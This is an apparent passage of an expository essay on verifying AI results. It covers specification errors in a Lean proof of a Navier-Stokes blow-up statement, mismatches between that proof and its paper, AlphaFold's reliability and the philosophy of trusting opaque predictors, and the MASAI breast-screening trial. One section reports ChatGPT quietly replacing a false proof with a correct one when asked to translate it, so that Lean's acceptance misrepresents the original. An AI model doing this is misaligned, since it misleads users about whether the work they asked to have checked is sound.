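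The theorem covers only flows with an exactly symmetric core and particular limits on their growth, so it doesn't establish Howlett's conclusion that OpenAI's method can never solve the problem without a force. Someone might keep the general strategy and drop one of those features. The theorem also leaves A open, because a different kind of flow might still break down without a force.

The force does not have to be strong, either. Cao, Chi and Nie (2026), in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, start with any smooth flow, calm it in one small spot, and insert a shrunken copy of OpenAI's blow-up there. They conclude that, for a fluid that starts at rest, every smooth force, including zero, has forces arbitrarily close to it that cause a blow-up. This holds only for measures of closeness that give little weight to fine detail. By those measures, a very weak force with the right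 intricate shape can cause a blow-up in a fluid at rest.

OpenAI solved the problem as the Clay Institute wrote it, and Fefferman told Quanta Magazine he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". But the result did not answer the question most specialists cared about. That specification error was in the English description from the start, so a perfect translation into Lean would have preserved it. OpenAI had suggested A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. A search over every version of a question is likely to answer the easiest one first, so loose wording does more harm than it did when only people worked on the problem. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

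### A statement that is true for a trivial reason

A kernel cannot detect a specification error, and a slip of one word can make a famous problem trivial.

The Clay description, for example, accepts a flow only if the squared speed, added up over all of space, is less than C at all times. (This C is a number, unrelated to statement C.) The text adds "bounded energy" in brackets but never says what C is. Mathematicians understand that the energy must always stay below some fixed number. If a translator instead writes that the energy must be less than every number, the condition rules out every possible flow, even still water, because energy is never negative and so is never less than −1.

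Statement C says that for some initial condition and some force, there is no acceptable flow. Under the faulty definition, even a fluid at rest with no force acting on it has no acceptable flow, so the proof takes a few lines. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, since the statement as written is true. Someone who looked only at the theorem's name and the list of axioms would think the problem had been solved.

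The error, an overly strict definition, makes this theorem easier to prove because the theorem says that something does not exist. For a theorem like A, which says that something exists, the danger is a definition that is too loose.

Lean requires every function to have a value for every input, which creates another trap. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of defining n as the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. A careful human reader would object to the definition, but Lean accepts it, because its function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. One can then define r as 1/(n + 1) and prove that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. In Lean, r is 1 and the equation reduces to 4 = 4.

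Bastounis and colleagues use a harder version of this example to prove that no program can always determine whether anything satisfies such a definition, even with a device that solves the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will eventually stop). The result has limited practical significance because it concerns the worst case and does not measure how often translations of ordinary theorems go wrong.

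### The readable proof and the Lean proof do not match

OpenAI released a 166-page paper along with the Lean code, which it described as a formalization of the paper's results. Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the two and found differences.

One of their examples is a lemma about undoing a derivative. The Lean version is weaker than the paper's because it needs m + 5 derivatives of the starting function to control the first m derivatives of the answer, whereas the paper's needs only m + 4. Both proofs break the function into waves and add up their contributions. In two dimensions, the sum is finite if the contributions shrink faster than the inverse square of the frequency. The paper's proof makes them shrink like the inverse cube, and the Lean proof makes them shrink like the inverse fourth power, which requires one more derivative.

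The other example comes from a part of the proof that statement C requires. The proof must show that any two flows with the same start and the same force are the same, because otherwise one could blow up while another stayed smooth. At one step, the paper bounds the effect of pressure using only the size of the difference between the two flows. The Lean version also uses how steeply that difference varies, and it reaches its bound by a different argument. Neither bound can easily be turned into the other.

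None of this casts doubt on the theorem, since the Lean proof does not use the paper's versions of these steps. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that OpenAI has confirmed the discrepancy. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports OpenAI's reply that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

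This can easily happen when an AI system revises its translation until Lean accepts it, because Lean does not compare the translation with the original. In a small experiment, Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. They asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT instead found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted it might well have concluded that the original argument was sound.

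Bastounis and colleagues say that a successful check of this kind may offer no confidence in the readable argument. That is too strong for a lemma that differs by one derivative, because a proof of a slightly weaker lemma is some evidence for the stronger one. But they are right that the paper still needs ordinary refereeing. Readers who only want to know whether C is true can ignore the paper, but those who want to learn the method or use one of the lemmas elsewhere will probably start with it, and the certificate does not cover it. The paper is also hard to referee. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University says that it "is not written for humans".

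### How often translations fail, and what helps

In the spring of 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 500,000 lines of code and 45,000 verified declarations (definitions and theorems). Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who looked at the results. Meta had reported that 56% of the target statements in one book were formalized, but Jack McCarthy could not find a single formalization without a fatal error and put the true figure at 0%. Brian Nugent examined the algebraic geometry, where Meta reported about 60%, and found that the successes appeared to be exactly the results that Mathlib already contained.

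These spot checks by critics show that the share of statements that compile can be a very poor guide to the share that are faithful. They do not give an error rate for all 26 books, and newer models may do better. Meta had also checked for faithfulness, but mostly with other AI systems. This is a weak substitute for an independent check, since a second model may misread a sentence in the same way as the first.

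The most useful defence against checking the wrong statement is a short statement built from definitions that many people already use. The Riemann hypothesis takes one line because Mathlib already defines the zeta function. Statement C has to spell out what counts as a smooth force, an acceptable start and a bounded energy, and a translator can get any of these wrong. Even the English version left out a condition. Fefferman's list of corrections adds that in the repeating case the pressure must repeat too. Without that condition, a still fluid with no force on it could also start moving all at once, at any speed, driven by pressure that keeps falling forever in one direction.

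Experts can also test a definition by trying to prove things that should follow from it. Proving that still water is an acceptable flow would be easy under the correct energy condition and impossible under the faulty one, so an attempt would quickly expose the mistake.

Having people other than the prover settle the formal statement in advance is even better. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), an online discussion among Lean users, Jason Rute calls for agreed "challenge files" for open problems. Comparator, the tool used on the Riemann proof, or the similar tool SafeVerify can then check submissions against these files. Experts still have to read the agreed statement, and long private definitions make this harder. At the time of the discussion, Formal Conjectures, a collection of open problems in Lean, relied on more than 4,000 lines of supporting code outside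 Mathlib.

Timothy Chow, another participant, distinguishes well-known conjectures from the ordinary lemmas of a new paper. A few experts can agree once on how to state a famous problem, and everyone else can rely on their work. Nobody does this for an ordinary lemma, and Chow thinks an average referee would find it very hard to confirm that a Lean version matches the text. Deutschlandfunk Nova reports that the Navier-Stokes mismatches were found only after two weeks of detailed checking. AI systems may make this work faster. Bastounis and colleagues pointed GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had used to write the Lean proof, to the two passages and asked whether the translation was faithful. Its response described each discrepancy in a little over three minutes.

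## AlphaFold: relying on a predictor because of its record

The only sure way to check a predicted protein structure is to determine the structure in a laboratory, whereas a proof in Lean comes with a file that anyone can check in minutes. Biologists still use many predicted structures that nobody has checked. The best known come from AlphaFold, a series of neural networks from Google DeepMind, and the main reason for relying on them is AlphaFold's accuracy on the proteins that people have checked.

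A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually folds into a particular shape, and much of what it does in a cell depends on that shape. AlphaFold predicts the position of each atom from the order of the amino acids. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work that led to AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version.

Biologists know in outline what information AlphaFold uses. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that change together across related species are probably close in space. AlphaFold combines this evidence with what it learned from experimentally determined structures. But it does not simulate the folding of the chain, so biologists cannot follow its prediction as a series of physical events. It calculates with numbers set during training, and Rathkopf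 (2025) points out in *From Hallucination to Reliability* that it is unclear whether any single one of those numbers represents anything.

### What one check costs

The traditional way to determine a protein's structure is X-ray crystallography. Researchers make and purify a large quantity of the protein, crystallize it and fire X-rays at the crystals. The detector records the strength of each scattered ray but not its phase, the point in its cycle at which the wave arrives. Researchers have to recover the phases to compute a density map, which shows where the electrons are in three dimensions. They then fit a model of the protein into the map. Growing the crystals can take months or years, and some proteins never form usable ones.

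Determining one protein structure experimentally costs roughly $100,000 on average. AlphaFold's public database holds predictions for about 200 million proteins, so checking them all at that price would cost about $20 trillion. Many of the database's users could not do the experiments anyway. *The rapid developments of membrane protein structure biology over the last two decades* (2023) says the free predictions are likely to attract cell biologists, geneticists and medicinal chemists, who do not determine structures themselves.

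AlphaFold has also made the experiments easier. Crystallographers often recover the phases by starting from a known structure that resembles the new one. *AlphaFold two years on* (2024) describes cases in which an AlphaFold prediction worked as the starting point after every structure in the public Protein Data Bank had failed. This saves a lot of work, but it makes the experiment a little less independent as a check on the prediction, because a wrong starting model can leave traces in the electron density map.

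### How a few checks came to support millions of predictions

DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank, so a good match with the structures in it would prove little. The important test was CASP, a contest held every two years. Its organizers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have determined but not yet released, and give the competing teams only the amino acid sequences. Assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results. This comparison is an output check for the proteins in the contest and system validation for all others.

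CASP's main score averages the percentages of residues (the amino acids in the chain) placed within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, and two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart. A prediction with 70% of its residues within 1 Å, 90% within 2 Å and all of them within 4 Å scores 90. Researchers at the contest regarded 90 as equivalent to experimental accuracy, according to a critical blog by the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project. At CASP14, in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4. The biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, whose own research AlphaFold 2 partly made obsolete, wrote in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that the organizers declared the problem solved for single protein chains and that most attendees seemed to agree.

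One laboratory that had supplied a protein for the contest found that the predictions for its two halves were accurate to within about 0.7 and 0.6 Å. Its members suspected fraud for a while, because colleagues had shared the coordinates over the internet. The organizers reassured them that the predictions for other targets were just as accurate. Their suspicion was reasonable, since a leak would have let a contestant copy the structure instead of predicting it.

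CASP gives an average over proteins, but a biologist wants to know how accurate the prediction is for one protein, or one part of it. AlphaFold gives every residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which predicts how well the distances between that residue and its neighbours will match the experimental ones. Researchers have to compare scores with experiments to learn how accurate a residue with a score of 90 tends to be, because the score does not mean a 90% chance of being right.

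In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (2023), Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues laid AlphaFold 2 predictions over the matching published structures and measured how far apart the corresponding residues were.

| Confidence score | Median error | Residues off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
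| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

Someone who downloads an unchecked structure can look up each residue's score and use a table like this to estimate how far off its position is likely to be, so a few hundred experiments can support claims about millions of proteins. For comparison, when crystallographers determine the same protein twice from different kinds of crystal, the median difference is 0.3 Å.

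An error rate of 10% in the top band is surprisingly high for "very high confidence", but the table is a slightly unfair test because the score predicts local accuracy and the table measures position in the whole structure. If AlphaFold gets two halves of a protein right but sets them at the wrong angle, many residues will be far from their true positions even though their surroundings are correct. Terwilliger and colleagues found a lot of this bending. They also found local errors, including a stretch of six residues in one protein that AlphaFold predicted with high confidence but placed outside the density.

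They also looked at side chains, the parts that distinguish one amino acid from another and often do a protein's chemical work. Among residues with scores of at least 70, 20% of the side chains differed clearly from the published structure, and 7% were incompatible with the X-ray data. Between two crystals of the same protein, the figures were 6% and 2%. The density maps used in this test started from AlphaFold's predictions and did not use the published structures, so any bias in them would have favoured AlphaFold. The papers that described these proteins had named 733 residues as worth discussing, and AlphaFold got 53 of them wrong, again 7%, so its predictions were no better in the places biologists cared about most.

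These rates come from 102 proteins (215 for some measurements) that had formed good crystals. Many of the 200 million proteins have not formed such crystals, and some never will. AlphaFold 2 assigned very high confidence to 73% of the residues in proteins from the bacterium *E. coli* but to only 36% of the residues in human proteins, partly because many human proteins have stretches with no fixed shape.

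### AlphaFold 3 and proteins without a fixed shape

AlphaFold 2 did not model most of what surrounds a protein in a cell, including the small molecules that bind to it. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including many drugs. Unlike AlphaFold 2, it builds structures with a diffusion model. The developers trained the network to remove random noise that they had added to known structures. To predict a new structure, the network starts from noise and removes it step by step.

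This brought a new kind of error. Some stretches of protein, called intrinsically disordered regions, change shape with their surroundings and have no single structure to predict. AlphaFold 3 sometimes predicts a compact fold for them anyway, an error its developers called hallucination. A reader who did not know that the region was disordered would have no reason to doubt the prediction.

Rathkopf describes how the developers dealt with this. They added predictions from an earlier system to the training data, because that system drew disordered regions as long, loose loops, and AlphaFold 3 learned to do the same. This greatly reduced the hallucinations but did not eliminate them. AlphaFold 3 also produces many candidate structures and ranks them. The ranking penalizes those in which atoms from different chains overlap and favours those that leave more of the protein exposed to water, as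 disordered regions usually are. Users also see the confidence scores, which tend to be low in disordered regions.

AlphaFold's confidence scores are not an independent check on the structure, because they come from another part of the same network, trained on much the same data. They still deserve attention because the developers tested them on proteins outside the training data and found that low scores identified disordered regions. The developers also found that the top-ranked candidate was more accurate when the system generated more candidates, as expected if the ranking tracks accuracy.

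In CASP16, the first contest after AlphaFold 3's release, predictions of single proteins were very good but those of RNA and DNA were generally poor. The assessments, published in 2025, found that the accuracy of the RNA and DNA predictions depended mostly on whether a closely related structure was already known. Proteins that change shape are also difficult to predict. Certain enzymes called E3 ligases are open when nothing is bound to them and closed when something is, but the developers reported that AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape in both cases. Rathkopf, in an August 2026 version of the paper, still holds that better training data will not eliminate hallucination. The argument is that there are about 10<sup>130</sup> possible chains of 100 amino acids, so any system that goes beyond its examples must sometimes guess in regions where the examples provide little information.

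### Computational reliabilism

Computational reliabilism is the philosophical theory that best fits this practice. Durán and Formanek (2018) developed it for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust*. They argue that nobody can justify a simulation's result by going through the computation, so the justification must come from outside it. They list four sources: checking the program and comparing its results with the world, testing whether results hold when the model changes, the history of similar methods that worked or failed, and expert knowledge.

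Durán later extended the theory to machine learning. In this version, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. Reliability is the algorithm's tendency to be right over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet, so a good record is only evidence of reliability. Durán describes three types of "reliability indicators" that people use to judge this tendency.

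Technical performance includes accuracy, error rates and how well an algorithm performs under new conditions. AlphaFold's CASP results and the tests of its confidence scores are indicators of technical performance.

Indicators of computer-based scientific practice concern how much established science has gone into the algorithm. AlphaFold has strong indicators of this type because it uses what biologists know about evolution, the fact that atoms cannot overlap, and the looseness of disordered regions. The network that sorted photographs into criminals and non-criminals had none, despite its impressive accuracy, and this is Durán's main reason for rejecting its results.

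AlphaFold's standing is more mixed on the social construction of reliability, which covers debate, replication and acceptance by the scientific community. The AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project cites a survey by Hill and Stein in which only 6% of structural biologists said they usually or always trust AlphaFold's results, and reports that researchers are publishing more experimental structures than before. The other 94% do not necessarily consider it unreliable, since a crystallographer who uses a prediction every day to start an experiment, and then corrects the side chains, could truthfully say that they don't usually trust the results.

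Taken literally, Durán's definition is too coarse for AlphaFold. Suppose AlphaFold is right often enough to count as reliable, and it gives a certain loop a confidence score of 45. Under the definition, a biologist is justified in believing the loop's predicted position because a reliable algorithm produced it. But more than three quarters of residues scoring below 70 were off by over 2 Å. It makes more sense to ask how reliable AlphaFold is for residues with the loop's score in that kind of protein. Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable in one context and not in another, but the definition needs to include this. Durán also leaves open how to weigh the indicators when they conflict.

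Rathkopf makes a similar correction by assessing the whole workflow, including the ranking, the confidence scores and the biologist who knows what a low score means. This also answers an objection from the philosopher Ramón Alvarado. He holds that rigorous science requires knowing how and why a method fails, and that opaque networks rule this out because nobody can trace an error to a step in the computation. Rathkopf replies that users only need to know under what conditions errors occur and enough about the subject to filter them out. Nobody can say which numbers in AlphaFold 3 cause it to predict a folded structure for a disordered region, but biologists know that it makes this error and what the error looks like. Rathkopf acknowledges that the reply works only where people already know a lot about the subject.

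### Does science need someone to trust?

Computational reliabilism leaves out trust between scientists, which many philosophers consider essential to science. No member of a large research team can check everything the others do, so each has to accept some results on trust. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that this has to be trust in Baier's full sense, which only a responsible person can betray. A scientist who fakes data wrongs their colleagues and can lose their job for it. Peer review and careful record-keeping reduce the need for trust, but they also depend on the honesty of the people involved.

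Scientists also use instruments that they do not understand. As Koskinen reconstructs the usual view, this is acceptable as long as somebody trustworthy understands how the instrument works and takes responsibility for it. A biologist may not understand the lenses of an electron microscope, but an engineer does. A large neural network cannot take responsibility, and nobody who could take responsibility for it understands how it reaches its results. Koskinen concludes that scientists rely on it blindly, and that existing accounts of trust in science cannot accommodate this.

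Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, offers AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample. Ortmann argues that to rely on an opaque system, people need convincing empirical evidence that it is reliable in the context at hand, and they need to trust the researchers who gathered that evidence. They do not need to trust that anyone understands how the system works inside.

This describes well how biologists came to rely on AlphaFold. The laboratories that supplied the CASP targets, the assessors who scored the predictions and the crystallographers who later tested them are all accountable for their work. But they can answer only for the tests they did. No one has vouched in this way for AlphaFold's predictions for kinds of protein that the tests left out, and for those Koskinen's description of blind reliance still seems right.

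Koskinen has since denied that developers can be epistemically responsible for what happens inside an opaque system. *Living with Uncertainty* replies that they can, and that some uncertainty about conclusions is inevitable even when humans do all the work.

In *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025), Zakharova asks whether untested predictions are scientific knowledge and presents three claims that cannot all be true: that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, that predictions are scientific knowledge only if they follow from established scientific principles, and that scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque. Zakharova rejects the third, arguing that knowledge belongs to science as a collective enterprise, so no individual has to understand the principles AlphaFold uses, provided that its predictions play the right part in research. This view is easier to apply to the predictions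 that biologists test and build on than to the many in the database that nobody has opened.

### Strange errors and the next unfamiliar protein

Ortmann's reply assumes that tests can establish how reliable a system is. Humphreys, whose definition of opacity most of this debate uses, came to doubt that counting errors is enough to establish this. He imagined a man called Roger who looks at photographs and says whether they show cubes. Roger is nearly always right, but he occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. Despite his low error rate, that mistake would make people wonder whether he had ever known what a cube was.

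Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, call a mistake strange if it results from an input feature that people would not notice or would consider irrelevant, and if anyone who knew the truth would find it wildly wrong. They argue that people can usually judge a human expert by the number of mistakes the expert makes because they already know roughly what human mistakes are like. People lack this knowledge about neural networks, so the same error rate justifies less confidence in a network.

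AlphaFold may make errors of this kind. Computer scientists have constructed pairs of proteins that differ in only five of their hundreds or thousands of residues, yet AlphaFold predicts very different shapes for the two. Changes that small usually leave a protein's shape much the same, but not always, so only an experiment could show which predictions are wrong. The compact folds that AlphaFold 3 gives to disordered regions can be badly wrong, but these errors are no longer very strange because biologists now know where to expect them.

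Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, tries to defend reliabilism against the problem of rare but serious errors. Durán proposes that users respond to such an error by running the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the error does not recur, it was probably bad luck and the algorithm may still be reliable. If it recurs, something is systematically wrong, and users should look for an indicator that was inadequate, incorrect or missing. They may also stop relying on the algorithm under the new conditions while still relying on it under the old ones, as a driver trusts their eyes on a clear day but not in fog. Biologists did much the same with AlphaFold 2, relying on it for single proteins but not for bound drugs.

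All of these measures start after somebody has noticed the error, and Durán assumes that the relevant community can recognize one. It can for a protein in CASP, but a serious error in an unchecked prediction looks like any other structure in a database of 200 million. Rerunning AlphaFold would not help much, because a systematic error would recur, and nobody would know it was an error without the experimental structure.

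Humphreys suggested accepting only systems whose errors never exceed a certain degree of strangeness. Rathkopf and Heinrichs reply that no finite set of tests can show that a system meets this condition, and that enforcing it might mean giving up an accurate system for a less accurate one with more familiar mistakes. The second objection is persuasive for protein structures, where the older methods were much worse.

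A good average can also hide a group of cases in which a system does badly. In an invented example, 95% of the proteins in a test resemble known ones, and the system gets 2% of these badly wrong. The other 5% resemble nothing known, and it gets 40% of those badly wrong. The overall rate of serious errors is 3.9%, but the rate for unfamiliar proteins is 40%. In *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) raise a related worry that doctors' beliefs could easily be false despite good evidence that their AI system is reliable.

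If AlphaFold mostly recalls structures similar to the one in question, its success should fade as proteins become less familiar, but it should extend further if AlphaFold has learned something true about how sequences determine shapes. *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?* (Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel, 2024) favours the second explanation. Philosophers have long argued that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories were not at least roughly true, and the paper applies the same reasoning to AlphaFold 2. The model's results at CASP14 give this argument some support, because the contest included proteins with no close relative of known structure. But we can't use the argument to work out where the learned regularities stop holding, and the E3 ligases show that they can fail for a protein with an ordinary sequence.

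The confidence scores are the best available guide to that boundary. A low score warns the user that the prediction for an unfamiliar protein may be wrong. A high score for an unfamiliar protein is more dangerous, because few experiments on such proteins are available to show how often high scores are wrong. Whether this matters depends on the use, and Schmidt and Blatt amend reliabilism to take account of the stakes. A median error of 1.1 Å is acceptable for comparing distantly related proteins, whose shapes differ by 2 or 3 Å anyway. But designing a drug to fit a pocket in a protein requires correct side chains, and Terwilliger and colleagues recommend doing the experiment for details like these.

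## Breast screening in Sweden: testing a system by its results for patients

A biologist who doubts an AlphaFold prediction can, at some expense, determine the protein's structure by experiment before relying on the prediction. But a radiologist reading a mammogram (a breast X-ray) has to decide whether to call the woman back before anyone can know whether she has cancer. Researchers in Sweden therefore tested an AI system by what happened to the women afterwards. In MASAI, the first randomized trial of AI in breast screening, they randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening or screening with AI support, and followed them for at least two years.

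### How the software changed the reading

In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. They recall a woman for further tests if they suspect cancer, and two radiologists meet to discuss difficult cases.

In the AI group, a neural network called Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above they could switch on marks around suspicious areas after reading the image without them. The researchers told them to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

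In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues analysed data from the first 80,000 women and reported how the cancers in the AI group were distributed.

| Risk score | Women | Cancers found at screening | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8 and 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
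| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The software clearly put most of the detectable cancers in the top group. The table slightly overstates its performance, though, because a radiologist who sees a score of 2 may look less carefully, and the table leaves out any cancer that nobody finds.

### Why nobody can certify a reading on the day

A high score does not mean that a woman has cancer. Of the 490 women in the top 1%, radiologists recalled 189, and 136 of these had cancer. Doctors established this by biopsy, which provides the ground truth for recalled women. Across the whole AI group, radiologists recalled 1,110 women and found 338 cancers.

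The other 51,933 women in that group were sent home. Doctors could not sensibly biopsy them because nobody had seen anything to sample. A cancer that a radiologist had missed might show up later as an interval cancer, meaning one diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. About 82 women in the AI group had an interval cancer, or roughly one for every 630 sent home.

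Even an interval cancer doesn't prove the reading was wrong, because some tumours appear or become visible only after the mammogram. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which about 20–30% of interval cancers already showed highly suspicious signs at the previous screening.

The opposite mistake, overdiagnosis, is harder still to detect. It means finding a cancer that grows so slowly it would never have harmed the woman. The biopsy correctly shows cancer, she has treatment she did not need, and nothing that happens later reveals this. Doctors can still estimate how often overdiagnosis happens by comparing large groups of women. Assigning women to the groups at random makes the comparison fair, because the groups should then start with about the same number of cancers.

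### What happened to the women

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening and the radiologists' workload. The interval cancers took longer to count, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reported them.

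| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom radiologists did not recall. The AI group needed 44.2% fewer readings. At 50 readings an hour, the rate Lång and colleagues assume, this saved about 970 hours of radiologists' time.

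The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but some of it may not reflect a benefit to patients. Screening found 338 of about 420 known cancers in the AI group (80%) and 262 of 355 in the other group (74%); the rest were interval cancers. The AI group had 65 more known cancers, although the two groups should have started out about equal. Chance may explain part of this gap. The rest must be cancers that would otherwise have come to light later, which may be easier to treat when found early, or cancers that would never have come to light. Finding either kind raises sensitivity, but only finding the first kind can help a patient. The AI group's sensitivity would still have been about 78% if it had had as many interval cancers as the other group.

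The benefit of finding more cancers depends largely on what kind they were. Of the 76 additional cancers found in the AI group, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not yet spread into the surrounding tissue. Low-grade in situ cancers are the most likely to be harmless, and the AI group had no more of their main type than the other group. It had 16 of the dangerous "triple-negative" invasive cancers, against 6 in the other group. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in grade I, which tends to grow slowly, with 100 against 67. Hernström and colleagues conclude that the software mostly helped find clinically relevant cancers early. That is probably right, though some of the grade I cancers may well have been overdiagnosed. The next screening round should help settle this, because cancers found early in this round can't turn up again then.

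This worry has a precedent. Lång and colleagues describe an older generation of detection software that increased the number of in situ cancers found by 34% but did not find more invasive ones. It also produced more false alarms, and its use in screening could not be justified. Transpara did much better on both the types of cancer found and the number of false alarms.

### How many women it would take to confirm a 12% fall

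The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower in the AI group, a reduction that an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, called non-significant. Some news reports were less careful and treated it as an established effect. Allegretto, for example, wrote in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that AI-supported mammography reduces interval cancers by 12%.

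The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference of 11. If the software had no effect, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 13 (the square root of 82 + 93). Gommers and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18 for the ratio of the two rates, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more.

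The trial was designed to answer an easier question. Because the software would save so much work, the researchers asked only whether they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. They narrowly could, since the upper end of the confidence interval was 1.18 and the limit was 1.20. If both groups had the same number of interval cancers, the upper end would have been about 1.34 and the trial would have failed this test.

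A trial that could confirm a 12% fall would have to be much larger. Suppose that AI support really does lower the rate from 1.76 to 1.549 per 1,000, and that researchers want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result. With N women in each group:

- The expected numbers of interval cancers are 0.00176N and 0.001549N, so the expected difference is 0.000211N.
- The typical chance variation in that difference (its standard error) is about √(0.00331N).
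- To be significant at the usual 5% level, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen four times out of five, the expected difference must be larger by another 0.84, or 2.8 standard errors in all.

Setting 0.000211N equal to 2.8 × √(0.00331N) gives an N of about 580,000 women per group. The trial would therefore need about 1.16 million women, eleven times as many as MASAI. The expected number of interval cancers would be about 1,020 in one group and 900 in the other. MASAI recruited its participants in 20 months, and at that pace its four sites would take about 18 years to recruit enough women for the larger trial.

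The same calculation gives MASAI only about a 13% chance of detecting a true 12% fall, so its non-significant result is very weak evidence against a benefit. MASAI also does not show whether AI support saves lives. An effect on deaths from breast cancer would be even harder to detect, because most women diagnosed at screening survive the disease and deaths from it often come many years later.

### One version, one workflow, one population

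MASAI is an unusually good system validation. It measured outcomes in patients and excluded almost nobody, and only 0.2% of the women opted out. It was also fairly independent of the developer, ScreenPoint. The Swedish Cancer Society and public bodies funded the trial and had no part in its design or analysis, but one of the researchers heads Norway's screening programme, which has a research agreement with ScreenPoint.

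However, the trial validated a combination of software and people. It used version 1.7.0 of Transpara, images from a single model of mammography machine, and 16 mostly experienced radiologists at one hospital unit. The radiologists often overruled the software. In the full trial they recalled only 38.9% of the women whom it placed at extra-high risk, and Hernström and colleagues credit this with keeping false alarms low. Screening with AI found 20% more cancers than screening without it among the first 80,000 women, and 29% more over the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the increase came from the radiologists learning to use the software. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may come to rely on it too much over the years.

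Invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, were the only main type of cancer found less often at screening with AI than without it, 31 compared with 40. A gap of this size could easily be due to chance, but it is worth monitoring.

Studies in other countries make it less likely that the result depends on conditions peculiar to southern Sweden. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports on a German study of 463,094 women, in which screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. German radiologists recall nearly twice as many women as those in MASAI did, so the software seems to help even where recall rates are quite different. In Denmark's national programme, the detection rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, and false alarms fell. Neither study was randomized, so other differences between the groups may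 have contributed.

Another review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, discusses MASAI alongside two other prospective trials. In a Korean programme where one radiologist reads each image, AI support raised detection by 13.8%. In ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist with AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists, and so did AI alone. The review calculates an average effect across the three trials, a 13% increase with a confidence interval from 17% fewer cancers to 55% more, but advises readers not to use it because the trials were designed to answer different questions. This is good advice, since a hospital that wants to replace a radiologist learns little from a trial in which a radiologist read every image.

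### What happens when the software changes

The first woman entered MASAI in April 2021, and the main result appeared nearly five years later, in January 2026. Developers update their software much more often than that. An update may improve the system's average performance but make it worse at detecting some kind of cancer, and because the network is opaque, nobody can find this out by reading what changed.

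Repeating the trial for each version is impractical because it would take nearly five years. Lång and colleagues planned instead to store the trial's mammograms and run updated versions on them, which takes only some computing. The outcomes are already known, so researchers can check whether a new version gives high scores to the women who turned out to have cancer, including those whose cancers were missed the first time.

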